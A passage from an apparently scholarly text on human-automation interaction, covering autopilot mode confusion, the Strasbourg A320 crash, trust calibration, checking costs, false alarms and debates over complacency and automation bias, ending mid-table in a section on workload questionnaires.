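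Rushby gave his imaginary pilot a simple and reasonable mental model: the pitch mode controls how the aircraft climbs, altitude capture controls where it stops, and capture stays on until the aircraft gets there. The mental model therefore needs only one yes-or-no entry, whether the aircraft is going to stop at the target. The system needs two, the pitch mode and whether capture is armed. The aircraft will really stop if capture is armed or the autopilot is already levelling off, and a joint state is consistent if the pilot's belief agrees with this. The search found the following sequence:

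| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed? | Pilot expects it to stop? | Will it stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | No |
| Pilot arms capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the target | Levelling off | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | **Yes** | **No** |

This is what happened to the captain, and a desktop computer of the late 1990s took a quarter of a second to find it.

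Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had analysed the incident by hand and proposed keeping capture armed until the aircraft reaches the target and the autopilot switches to holding altitude. When Rushby made this change in his model, the search found a new surprise: a pilot who paused the climb by selecting altitude hold would now unintentionally switch capture off. After he fixed that, the next search found that pressing the capture button a second time during levelling off would disarm capture while the aircraft continued to level off. He then made the button do nothing in that mode.

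The fourth search found no surprises. By then the system could reach only seven joint states: three ordinary pitch modes, each with capture on or off, and levelling off with capture on. Even in a system this small, two careful experts had proposed a repair with a side effect they did not report, although they had warned that the change might conflict with other design goals.

Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann, who developed a related method, concentrated on whether the display and the manual give the operator enough information to do her task. Suppose that two states of a machine look identical on the display, but the same button has different results in each. An operator who goes by the display will expect the same result both times, so she must be wrong at least once, however well trained she is. Only a change to the display or the machine can fix this. She doesn't need to distinguish every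 internal state, though. She can safely treat two states as one if they lead to the same results in everything that matters for her task.

Degani and Heymann's method checks the operator's model of a machine for three faults: it may put the machine in the wrong mode, omit a mode change that the machine can make, or include one that the machine will not make. Later researchers applied similar checks to cars. Byrnes and Sturton (2019), in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, found 52 state changes in which a system could fail to inform the driver properly of what it was doing. They also found 23 that the written specification left ambiguous, so two manufacturers could follow it and build cars that behaved differently. A driver who learned on one would then have the wrong mental model of the other.

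### What such a proof cannot show about people

A search that finds no surprises proves something only about the descriptions of the operator's mental model and the system, and either description may be wrong. Rushby had no access to any pilot's mental model, so he chose one that seemed plausible, and he wrote that he had no idea whether his description of the autopilot matched the real one. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, a review of the field by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, likewise describes these proofs as applying to an "appropriately scaled model" of a system.

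A positive result from the search is more trustworthy than a negative one, because an engineer can check whether the sequence it found is possible on the real machine. Some sequences will be impossible. Rushby left out the physics of flight, for example, so his model allows an aircraft to arrive at an altitude before getting near it. He accepted a few false alarms to avoid missing real faults.

The method also ignores time and frequency. The model treats turning the vertical speed wheel a tenth of a second after a mode change as the same event as turning it a minute later, although a pilot would have time to read the new mode only in the second case. It also doesn't distinguish a surprise that would happen every week from one that would happen once in the life of the fleet. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, combined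 model checking with a simulation that includes the passage of time. A simulation can represent timing much better, but it follows only the sequences that someone chooses to run.

Rushby tried to represent one human weakness, faulty memory, by adding an event that randomly flips the pilot's belief about whether capture is on. He also added a light that shows whether capture is armed. If the pilot reads the light before every action, no surprises remain, but the method does not predict whether she will read it. Rushby acknowledged that it also leaves out excessive demands on attention and the difficulty of recalling the right mental model.

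### Strasbourg, 1992

On the night of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 descending to Strasbourg flew into a mountain about 10 nautical miles from the runway, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. Mode errors have played a part in other crashes, but this is the best-known example because the possible mistake is so simple.

The A320's autopilot could fly a descent at a set vertical speed, in feet per minute, or a set flight path angle, in degrees. The pilot set both with the same knob and read both in the same window. As the FAA describes it, a descent of 3,300 feet a minute appeared as "-33" and a descent of 3.3 degrees as "-3.3". Each click changed the setting by 100 feet a minute or a tenth of a degree, depending on the mode, so 33 clicks from zero produced either descent.

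The captain had briefed a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. Vertical speed is ground speed multiplied by the tangent of that angle, which is 0.058. At an assumed ground speed of 145 knots, or about 14,700 feet a minute, the aircraft should have descended at about 850 feet a minute. The Commission of Investigation gave approximately 800 feet a minute for the published approach at the normal speed. At 170 knots, the ground speed the Commission used to analyse the start of the descent, the rate would be about 990 feet a minute. The aircraft actually descended at 3,300 feet a minute, between three and four times as fast as it should have.

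The flight recorder did not store the autopilot's mode, so the investigators had to infer it from how the aircraft descended. This autopilot starts to ease the aircraft out of its initial dive before it reaches the target. In vertical speed mode, with a target of 3,300 feet a minute, it would have started 1,050 short of that, at 2,250. In angle mode, it would have started at about 1,965, even at the steepest setting of 9.9 degrees. The recorder showed the change at about 2,250, so vertical speed mode was almost certainly active.

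The investigators were less sure how the wrong command came about. The Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) states that they could not identify a scenario "with any certainty", and it rates two explanations as "quite probable":

- The crew believed that the autopilot was in angle mode. They may have forgotten to change the mode, or pressed the wrong button. An identical button, which switched the altitude display to metres, was right next to the knob.
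- The crew knew that the autopilot was in vertical speed mode, but dialled in "33" because that was the number from the briefing, without thinking about the units.

Only the first of these is mode confusion, because in the second the crew had the right mode in mind but the wrong number. Accounts of the crash often present mode confusion as the established cause. In its summary, the FAA calls the accidental use of vertical speed mode "highly probable", which is stronger than the investigators' wording. The Commission of Investigation did single out confusion between the two modes as probable in its recommendations, and it considered an equipment fault unlikely.

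Whichever explanation is right, the crew then did not notice a very steep descent for about 45 seconds. A formal check like the one described above would probably not have predicted this. The window showed the active mode in letters, so the two settings did not look identical, and a check that assumed the pilot read the letters before acting would have found no mismatch between what the pilot expected and what the aircraft did. But the letters were about a third the size of the numbers, and a pilot could read them only from directly in front. The main flight display also showed the mode, with a box around it for ten seconds after a change, but it did not show the selected descent rate.

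The vertical speed indicator should also have alerted the pilots by turning amber about 40 seconds before impact. Twelve seconds later, the captain extended the airbrakes, so he had evidently noticed that the aircraft was speeding up, but he did not ask why. The Commission of Investigation thought that the pilots had almost stopped monitoring their descent because they were busy lining up with the runway. As a further explanation, it said that people filter what they see through their existing picture of the situation, so a signal that contradicts the picture has to be much stronger to be noticed. On this view, a wrong belief about the mode makes the operator less likely to notice the evidence against it.

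Inexperience probably made this worse. The captain had flown the A320 for 162 hours and the co-pilot for 61. The Commission cited an estimate that pilots need about 800 hours on such an aircraft before they have a clear idea of what they do and don't know about it. Reported incidents suggested that crews made this kind of error and failed to notice it for some time about once in every 100,000 flying hours. A320s had flown 1.4 million hours by the end of 1992, which would imply roughly 14 such errors. Most crews who made the mistake must have caught it before it did any harm.

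The Commission could not show that the layout of the controls caused the crash, but recommended changing the display. The window later showed all the digits of a vertical speed, such as "-3300".

### Out of the loop

An operator who only watches an automated system has less reason to think about what it is doing than one who controls it, and researchers have studied how much this affects her ability to take over. In experiments published in 1979 and 1981, Christopher Wickens and Colin Kessel found that people who controlled a simulated system by hand noticed a change in how it responded sooner than people who watched an autopilot control it. The people controlling it by hand could also feel the change through the control stick, so their advantage may have come from this extra information rather than from closer attention.

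Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, used a task with nothing to feel. Participants chose routes for a car journey, with different amounts of help from an expert system, an early kind of AI that applies rules written by people. There were five arrangements:

1. The participant chose alone.
2. The system recommended a route and the participant chose.
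3. The system chose, and acted if the participant agreed.
4. The system chose, and acted unless the participant objected.
5. The system chose and acted alone.

The expert system then failed, and the participants had to choose routes themselves. Those who had worked with automation took longer to decide, and slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness. Full automation lowered awareness more than the intermediate arrangements did. Participants with automation could still report the basic facts on the screen (the first level of awareness) about as well as the others, but they lacked an understanding of what those facts meant for the choice of route (the second level).

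That pattern helps to distinguish between three possible reasons an operator falls out of the loop: she stops watching, automation changes the information she gets, or she takes in the information passively instead of using it to decide something. People who had stopped watching should have done badly on the basic facts too. Endsley and Kiris concluded that passive processing was the most likely cause. If so, reminding operators to pay attention will not help much, because they are already looking at the right things, and giving them decisions to make should help more.

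Endsley and Kiris demonstrated a loss of a few seconds, which matters less to someone planning a car journey than to a pilot. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), a later experiment by Endsley and David Kaber, complicates the explanation. It tested many ways of sharing a faster-moving control task between people and a computer. When the computer carried out the actions, people did better as long as it worked but recovered less well when it failed. When the computer chose between options, people had a lower workload and better situation awareness, although their performance hardly improved.

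According to the passive-processing account, people who hand over decisions should understand less. The two results may differ because the later task was more demanding, so handing over decisions freed attention for following the situation. People choosing a route already had enough attention, so they gained nothing by handing over the decision. If so, the effect of automating a decision on understanding depends on how busy the operator is, and a designer can't predict it from the degree of automation alone.

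In a talk, *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, Endsley separated intentional from unintentional changes in what the operator can perceive. A designer may remove a gauge on purpose because the automation now monitors it, or a new control system may happen to eliminate a vibration that pilots relied on. The Strasbourg investigators mentioned a similar loss in the A320, which lacked some of the physical cues of older aircraft. Adding information back does not always help, as Vogl and colleagues found with Army aviators.

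### When there is no list of modes

Some AI systems still have modes. A coding agent may have one mode that only proposes changes to a program and another that makes them, and a user can confuse the two just as a pilot can confuse an autopilot's modes. Rushby's method would work on those modes but not on the learned model underneath, which has no short list of states that an engineer could write down and an operator could learn.

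The operator instead needs an idea of the model's error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and the cases it gets wrong. If she wrongly expects the model to be right, she accepts an error, and if she wrongly expects it to be wrong, she wastes time redoing good work or replaces it with something worse. These mismatches correspond to the inconsistent joint states of an autopilot, but nobody can search for all of them. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10<sup>80</sup> strings of twenty words, and for many questions that people really ask, nobody has a correct answer to compare with the model's.

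When an autopilot changes mode, a label in the cockpit at least changes too. A language model has no such indicator when it moves from a subject it handles well to one it handles badly, and its prose can sound just as confident. The operator has to learn from examples where the model is unreliable, so what she learns depends on which errors she happens to see.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied this kind of learning with a simulated classifier. People recruited online repeatedly decided whether to accept its advice about whether a product was defective, then found out if they had been right. The researchers controlled which products the classifier got wrong. People worked better with it when a simple rule described its errors, such as one based on one or two visible features of the product. They also did better when the classifier was consistently wrong on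 such products than when it was wrong on only some of them. So when two systems are equally accurate, people work better with the one whose errors are more predictable.

In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues found that improving an AI system can make the human-AI team perform worse. Suppose a system is right in 80 of 100 cases, and its user has learned exactly which ones. She accepts its advice in those 80 and handles the other 20 correctly herself, so the team makes no errors. An update then raises the system's accuracy to 90 percent. It is now right in 72 of the original 80 cases and in 18 of the other 20. The user doesn't know about the change and still accepts the system's advice in the original 80 cases, so the team now makes eight errors.

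Bansal and colleagues measured this with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In the example it is 72 ÷ 80, or 0.9. They showed that ordinary retraining often produced incompatible updates on real data, including medical and credit records, and that developers could reduce the problem by penalising new errors during training, though this sometimes lowered accuracy slightly.

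Those experiments are no longer a good guide to what AI can do, because they used simple classifiers with artificial errors. The arithmetic still holds, but it assumes a user who knows the old boundary perfectly. A user with only a vague idea of the boundary loses less from an update. Most users of current systems probably have only a vague idea of it, because companies replace the systems every few months and no simple rule describes their errors.

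People have consistent ideas about where a language model will succeed. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, showed people whether a model had answered one question correctly and asked how this changed their expectations about another. They collected about 19,000 judgements across 79 kinds of task. The judgements were regular enough for a computer to predict, and they resembled the way we generalise about one another. For example, we presume that somebody who can answer a hard physics question can answer an easy one.

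Vafa and colleagues found that when mistakes had serious consequences, more capable language models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people would choose to give them. A good answer to one question made people confident that the model could answer others that it couldn't, whereas a weaker model made so many visible mistakes that people used it less. GPT-4 is old by now, and newer models fail on fewer easy questions, but the same misjudgment can occur with any system whose pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from a person's.

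### How accurate people think a language model is

With a language model, the operator can also use the answer itself as evidence. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) tested how well people do this. They showed people answers that GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o had given to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, along with the models' explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible answers.

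People who read the models' normal explanations overestimated how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made people more confident still, though the answers were no more accurate. The models' internal confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than people did, so the explanations were leaving out useful information about reliability. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the internal confidence, expressing doubt where it was low, people's estimates became more accurate and they got better at spotting wrong answers.

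Someone who doesn't know the answer to a question has little to judge a reply by except how it is written, so using length as a clue is understandable. A person who gives a long, detailed explanation often knows the subject, but a language model can write one about anything. The participants also judged isolated questions, with nothing at stake and no way to look anything up. People who work with a model every day in a field they know may do better.

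The models in this experiment are several generations old. As models improve, users have less room to overestimate their average accuracy, because it is closer to 100%, but telling right answers from wrong ones may not get any easier. Suppose a user knows that a model gets 95 of 100 answers right, but she has time to check only 20. If nothing distinguishes the wrong answers, she will find one of the five errors on average. If the wording of the answers reflected the model's uncertainty well enough to put four of the five errors among the 20 least confident answers, she would find four by checking those 20.

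## How misplaced trust leads to errors, in decision models and laboratory experiments

An operator who has time to check only 20 of a language model's 100 answers has to trust the other 80. That may be sensible even if a few of them turn out to be wrong, but not if her trust doesn't match how reliable the model is. A careful operator and a careless one may miss the same error, so they can be hard to tell apart from outside, and researchers disagree about how to do it.

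### How trust forms and changes

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the standard account, describes trust as an attitude that arises from an operator's beliefs about a system. This attitude helps to form an intention to rely on the system, which may lead to actual reliance. A lack of time can prevent the operator from acting on that intention, so an observer cannot tell how much a controller trusts the landing assistant just by watching what she does.

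The beliefs draw on three kinds of information. Performance is the system's record, such as how many of the assistant's sequences have worked. Process is how the system operates, such as whether it takes the wind into account. Purpose is what its designers built it for. New users have seen little of a system's performance, so they often start from its purpose. Trust tends to be fragile when it rests on only one kind of information. A controller who trusts the assistant only because it has never failed loses that reason at the first failure, but one who understands why it failed can go on trusting it for other work.

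People judge a system by its reputation and how they feel about it, as well as by reasoning. Lee and See thought that feelings influence reasoning more than the reverse. In one experiment they describe, people responded more slowly to warnings when some were false, but gossip that false alarms were rarer than they really were counteracted the effect.

Reliance also affects trust. An operator who uses a system sees how well it works, while one who avoids it learns little and has no reason to change her mind. This is especially a problem with automation that carries out actions. An operator can ignore the conflicts that an assistant highlights and still see whether the assistant was right, but someone who runs a pump by hand doesn't find out how well the automatic controller would have run it. Two operators who start with slightly different levels of trust can therefore end up with one using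 the automation for everything and the other not using it at all.

Trust lags behind changes in the system. Lee and Neville Moray found that people's trust in a simulated pasteurisation plant declined over a period after a fault and then recovered gradually. A simple type of equation described this fairly well. Let *T* be the operator's trust now and *W* the level that the system's present performance would eventually produce. Trust changes at a rate of (*W* − *T*) ÷ *τ*, where *τ* is a time constant. The bigger the gap between *W* and *T*, the faster trust changes, and 37% of the gap remains after each period *τ*.

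Suppose that a controller's time constant is 20 landing sequences and her trust in the assistant is 95 out of 100. The wind becomes unsteady, and the assistant's performance now warrants a trust of only 60. Her trust is still about 73 after 20 sequences and about 62 after 60. She trusts the assistant too much throughout, although she is learning from experience as she should. A shorter time constant would correct her trust sooner, but it would also make her overreact to a single bad sequence. In Lee and Moray's data, a time-series equation of this kind accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in how much operators relied on the automation.

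Trust depends on the kind of fault as well as its size. In the experiments that Lee and See reviewed, a small fault with unpredictable effects reduced trust more than a large but constant error, and people would rely on faulty automation if they knew about the fault in advance. This agrees with Bansal and colleagues' finding that people work better with a classifier whose errors follow a simple rule. Early experience also has a lasting effect, so a system that starts badly and improves earns less trust than one that starts well and gets worse. Estimates of the reliability below which trust falls sharply range from 60% to 90%, so there is probably no general threshold.

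Reliance also depends on self-confidence. In a study of a navigation aid for drivers, the aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among people driving in a familiar city, who were confident of finding their own way. Self-confidence can be as misplaced as trust. In another study, the automation copied each person's own performance, so it was exactly as good as they were, yet people still had more confidence in themselves.

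Lee and See's definition of trust has lasted better than their model. Chiou (2024) argues in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* that the model suits tasks in which a person supervises a system and decides whether to accept its signals. She expects trust in more autonomous and interactive systems to depend more on whether people and systems have compatible values and on how they come to depend on each other. The decision models and experiments below mostly concern the simpler case in which a person accepts or checks one output at a time.

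### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See used resolution and specificity, as well as calibration, to judge how well a person's trust fits a system. Resolution is how much trust differs between levels of capability. If the assistant's accuracy dropped from 99% to 80% and the controller's trust hardly changed, her trust would have poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function of the system or a particular moment. A controller's trust has high specificity if she trusts the assistant's arrival times but not its proposed sequence, or trusts both until the wind changes.

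Trust that is well calibrated on average can still be seriously wrong in particular conditions. Suppose that the assistant is right 99% of the time in steady wind and 80% of the time in shifting wind, and that the wind is steady three-quarters of the time. The assistant is then right about 94% of the time overall. A controller who always expects it to be right 94% of the time trusts it slightly too little in steady wind and far too much in shifting wind. Her trust also needs resolution and specificity if it is to match the assistant's reliability in the current wind.

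People can be at least somewhat specific about which automation they trust. Lee and Moray, and later Muir and Moray, found that a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently, although the operators could see which controller had failed.

### Misuse, disuse and abuse

Besides misuse (overreliance) and disuse (neglect of a system that would help), Parasuraman and Riley (1997) describe use and abuse. *Use* is the operator's choice to switch automation on or off. *Abuse* occurs when designers or managers automate a task without proper regard for the effects on the people who have to work with the result. Abuse can cause both misuse and disuse. For example, a manufacturer who fears lawsuits might make an alarm so sensitive that operators learn to ignore it.

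Misuse and disuse are kinds of reliance, so they differ from having too much or too little trust, although misplaced trust and misplaced reliance often occur together. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people were more likely to disuse an automated aid than a human one, even though they said they preferred the automated one.

Disuse is common in experiments, though it gets less attention than misuse because it rarely causes a dramatic accident. Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, recruited 128 people online for a simplified naval task. Each participant steered a ship among six others, one of which was secretly hunting or shadowing the participant's ship. All the ships made a random move about a quarter of the time, which made the hostile one hard to spot. In earlier experiments, people without help had identified both the hostile ship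 and its behaviour about half the time.

Patton and colleagues added an aid that highlighted the most likely suspect. It was imperfect but much more accurate than an unaided person. Participants often followed it and became faster and more accurate, but they still did worse than they could have. Half of them also saw a reason for each suggestion, but this made little difference. Patton and colleagues describe this as the usual result with a superior aid, where the team does better than the person alone but not as well as the aid.

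Overriding a good aid makes the team less accurate unless the operator can tell when the aid is likely to be wrong. Suppose an aid is right 90% of the time and the operator 50% of the time, and she overrides it in a fifth of cases, chosen more or less at random. The team is then right in 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% of cases, eight percentage points worse than the aid alone.

### When a check is worth its cost

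An operator doesn't have to choose between accepting an output and replacing it, because she can also check it. Whether she should depends on four quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the output is wrong
- *c*, the chance that a check catches the error if there is one
- *L*, the loss that she avoids by catching it
- *k*, the cost of the check, in the same units as the loss

If she doesn't check, her expected loss is *p* × *L*. If she does, errors still get through with probability *p* × (1 − *c*), so her expected loss falls to *p* × (1 − *c*) × *L*, but she incurs the cost *k*. She should therefore check if the reduction in expected loss, *p* × *c* × *L*, is greater than *k*.

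Suppose a check costs 2 and catches 60% of errors, and each error that gets through costs 500. If the system is 99% reliable, checking an output saves 0.01 × 0.6 × 500 = 3 on average, which is more than the check costs. At 99.9% reliability, it saves only 0.3, so the check is not worth making. The saving equals the cost when one output in 150 is wrong, a reliability of about 99.3%. The table shows the results for 10,000 outputs.

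| | 99% reliable | 99.9% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 100 | 10 |
| Total loss if she checks nothing | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Loss from errors that get past her if she checks everything | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Cost of those checks | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Total loss if she checks everything | 40,000 | 22,000 |

With the more reliable system, the best policy is never to check, and an operator who follows it misses all ten errors. Anyone who investigated one of those errors would find that she had accepted the output without checking it, and that a check would probably have revealed the problem. With the less reliable system, she should check every output, but she still misses 40 of the 100 errors. A missed error therefore does not by itself show that she checked too little.

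The rule goes wrong if her estimate of reliability is wrong. If she thinks the system is 99.9% reliable when it is really 99% reliable, she checks nothing and loses an extra 10,000 over the 10,000 outputs. If she makes the opposite mistake, she loses 17,000 on unnecessary checks. With these figures, she loses more by trusting too little than by trusting too much, but she would experience it as a little time spent every day, whereas trusting too much would lose her nothing on most days and 500 on a few.

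It takes a lot of experience to tell the two systems apart. A system that is 99% reliable has a 37% chance of producing 100 correct outputs in a row, so a perfect record of that length does little to distinguish them. The chance of 300 in a row is about 5%, but she catches only 60% of the errors even when she checks everything, so there is a 16% chance that she would notice nothing wrong in 300 outputs. If she has stopped checking, she learns about errors only from the damage they do, perhaps long afterwards. Occasional checks therefore have a benefit that the rule as stated leaves out. Besides catching errors, they help her judge whether the system is still as reliable as she thinks.

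Specific trust saves a lot of checking. Suppose that 91 of the less reliable system's 100 errors fall among 1,000 outputs of a kind she can recognise, such as landing sequences in shifting wind. If she checked only those 1,000, she would catch about 55 errors at a cost of 2,000. Checking all 10,000 would catch 60 at a cost of 20,000.

In practice, *k* also varies from minute to minute. It rises when a controller is busy, because a check then takes time from something else that matters. If it rises from 2 to 4, checking a 99% reliable system is no longer worthwhile, and she may be right to accept outputs that she would have examined on a quieter day. However, the rule undervalues checks that help her follow the traffic, since she will need to know where the aircraft are if the assistant hands the task back. It also doesn't specify who does the checking and who would suffer from a missed error.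 In aviation, the operator does the checking, but most of the people who would suffer are passengers.

### False alarms and silence

Many automated systems give no output at all most of the time. They watch for a rare event and sound an alarm if they detect one. Suppose that an event really happens in one case out of 100, the alarm detects 95% of real events, and it also goes off in 5% of cases where nothing has happened. In 10,000 cases the results would be:

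| | Alarm | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real event | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No event | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or about 16%, are real, although a seller could truthfully advertise the system as 95% accurate. Most alarms are false because there are 99 times as many chances for a false alarm as for a correct one. If real events were ten times rarer, only about 2% of alarms would be real. An operator who works with such a system will learn that its alarms are usually wrong.

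She should still investigate every alarm, even though she expects five out of six to be false. With the same costs as before, checking an alarm is worth 0.16 × 0.6 × 500, or about 48, and costs only 2. But if each investigation meant shutting down a factory at a cost of 60, she would be right not to respond to an alarm on its own.

Silence is much more trustworthy, since only five of the 9,410 silent cases, or about one in 1,900, contain a real event. Checking one of them is worth about 0.16, which is too little to justify the check. A sensible operator therefore again misses some events, in this case all five that the alarm misses.

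Acting on an alarm and relying on silence are therefore separate decisions that require different evidence. Joachim Meyer, whose work Lee and See describe, called the first compliance and the second reliance. False alarms are a reason to be slower to act when the alarm sounds, and missed events are a reason to keep looking when it doesn't. Meyer found that people were more cautious about systems that signal a problem than about those that signal that all is well. An operator with a single overall level of trust would get at least one decision wrong, because false alarms would also make her doubt the system when it was silent.

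Designers can trade one kind of error for the other by changing how much evidence triggers the alarm. Suppose a stricter setting reduces false alarms from 5% to 1% but also reduces the detection rate from 95% to 80%. About 45% of alarms are now real, so operators would probably respond to them more readily. But the system now misses 20 events instead of 5, and operators have no more reason than before to look for them.

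### Constant and variable reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the best-known experiment on complacency, which tested whether people stop watching automation that behaves consistently. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They kept a target centred and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they had to catch any malfunction that the automation missed.

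The automation caught a constant share of malfunctions for some participants, either 87.5% or 56.25%, and alternated between the two rates every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with constant automation detected about 33% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 82% for people whose automation varied. When participants had nothing to do except monitor, they detected failures very efficiently whether or not the automation varied. People miss a reliable system's failures when other tasks compete for their attention. Watching such a system is evidently not too hard or too dull in itself, at least for half an hour.

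According to Lee and See, the findings were the same when Parasuraman and other colleagues repeated the experiment with experienced pilots, and separately with infrequent failures. This addresses the possible objections that the original participants were novices and that the automation failed unrealistically often. In a further experiment, the same researchers handed the monitoring task back to participants for ten minutes, after which participants were substantially better at detecting failures. The benefit resembles that of variable reliability, which also interrupts long stretches in which the automation seems to need no attention.

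None of this directly shows that people missed failures because they trusted the automation. A related study used a questionnaire to measure people's general tendency towards complacency, then gave them automation of constant reliability. Those who scored high detected 53.4% of its failures and those who scored low only 18.7%, the opposite of what one would expect. Lee and See suggested that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to how a system is performing. In a 2025 experiment, Griffiths and colleagues likewise found that students whose trust had risen were more likely to resolve a conflict the automation missed. Either result could be due to chance, but together they make it risky to assume that people who fail to check automation trust it.

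### Omission and commission

Parasuraman and colleagues studied what happens when automation takes over monitoring. A decision aid only reports events or recommends actions and leaves the operator to act, so she can make two kinds of error. She makes an error of omission if she misses an event because the aid did not report it, and an error of commission if she follows a recommendation that other available evidence contradicts.

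In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) looked for both errors. They divided 80 student volunteers into two groups and gave both a basic flight simulator, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). One group had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions, and the other had only the instruments. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, while the instruments, which both groups could see, were always right.

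When the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the instruments contradicted its recommendation, students with the aid followed it about 65% of the time. The first result is stronger evidence of harm because both groups faced the same events with the same instruments.

*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a report on the same line of research, found that the aid also modestly improved performance on the events it handled correctly. Whether an aid helps overall therefore depends on how often it fails. If the improvement were two percentage points, performance would be two points better on each event the aid announced and 38 points worse on each one it missed, so the aid would do more good than harm if it missed fewer than one event in 20. This assumes that all events matter equally.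 If the missed events are unusual and dangerous, the aid would have to be much more reliable to be worth having.

The two kinds of error seem to need different remedies. In a later experiment by Skitka and colleagues, training focused on automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. The training probably reduced only errors of commission because an operator can learn to check the instruments each time the aid makes a recommendation, but has no such cue when the aid is silent. To avoid errors of omission, she would have to keep checking the instruments all the time, and then the aid would save her little work.

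These participants were mostly students with nothing at stake, and the aid was simple. Trials with doctors and other skilled workers are a better guide to how people treat advice from modern AI.

### Is it complacency?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that experiments like these don't demonstrate complacency. Calling an operator complacent implies that she checked too little, which requires a standard for how much she should have checked. Without such a standard, the label just blames her for the outcome. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they objected to such blame because the real cause may be a badly designed system.

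The checking rule already shows part of their argument, that the best policy can miss every failure. The best policy can also miss failures when an operator has to divide her attention between several displays. Suppose her other tasks allow her to look at a gauge once every 12 seconds, and a fault shows on it for 10 seconds. She will see the fault only if she looks during those 10 seconds, so she misses one in six however conscientious she is. If she looked at the gauge more often, she would miss more elsewhere. Moray later called monitoring "eutactic" if it best balances what the operator gives up by looking against the chance of a failure. An operator who looks less often than that is complacent, and one who looks more often is too sceptical.

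Bagheri and Jamieson tried to supply the missing standard in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They calculated the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, then compared this with data on what people had actually done. According to their model, people should have looked at the automated task equally often whether or not the automation was reliable. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have, but they became more efficient with time. If reliable automation had gradually made them complacent, they should have become less efficient, so Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not explain their poor monitoring.

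Their model is also open to question. Reliability matters a great deal in the checking rule but not at all in their model, so the two standards could lead to opposite judgements of the same operator. Anyone who builds such a model has to decide how bad it is to miss a malfunction compared with letting the target drift off centre. Participants have to decide this for themselves unless the experimenter tells them, so an operator who seems complacent may have thought that the manual tasks mattered more.

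Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey defended the concept of complacency in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), but accepted that a missed failure is not enough to show it. They wanted researchers to use the term only if an operator monitors an automated system less often than some standard requires and her performance suffers as a result. They pointed to newer experiments that measured checking directly, by tracking people's eyes or recording which displays they opened before accepting a diagnosis. Many people in these experiments looked at less information than they needed to verify the diagnosis.

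This answers the complaint that researchers inferred checking from results. It only partly answers the complaint about standards, because completely verifying a diagnosis may take more information than is worth collecting. By the checking rule, someone who verifies every output of a 99.9% reliable system is wasting time. A more convincing test would give participants explicit penalties for checks and errors and enough practice to learn the system's reliability. Anyone who still checked less than the rule recommends would be complacent by Moray and Inagaki's own standard.

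Parasuraman and Manzey also argued that complacency and automation bias overlap, since both depend on where operators direct their attention, and that experts as well as novices are susceptible. They concluded that training cannot prevent automation bias. This conclusion fits the errors of omission in the crew experiment, but it is too strong in general because training reduced errors of commission there.

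The dispute affects what an employer should do about missed errors. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) warned that the term "over-reliance" can lead organisations to retrain people or change procedures when the errors may have other causes. If an operator trusts the system too much, showing her its real failure rate should help. If she already knows the failure rate and has sensibly decided that checking is not worth the time or effort, the designer has to make checks quicker or easier. In the earlier example, a display that cut the cost of a check from 2 to 0.2 would make even the 99.9% reliable system worth checking.

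## How workload, understanding and trust are measured, and whether they explain failures

Explaining why a controller missed an error requires knowing how busy she was, what she knew and how much she trusted the system. Researchers can't observe these states directly, so they ask people about them, test what people know, or infer the states from behaviour and bodily signals. The results often disagree, and some critics think that the terms "workload", "situation awareness" and "trust" only relabel failures without explaining them.

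### Questionnaires and freezes

The best-known workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, the operator rates it from 0 to 100 on six scales. The item for time pressure, for example, is "How hurried or rushed was the pace of the task?" In the full version, she also looks at all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to her workload. The number of times she picks a scale becomes its weight. A controller's answers might look like this:

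| Scale | Rating | Times picked |
|---|---|---|
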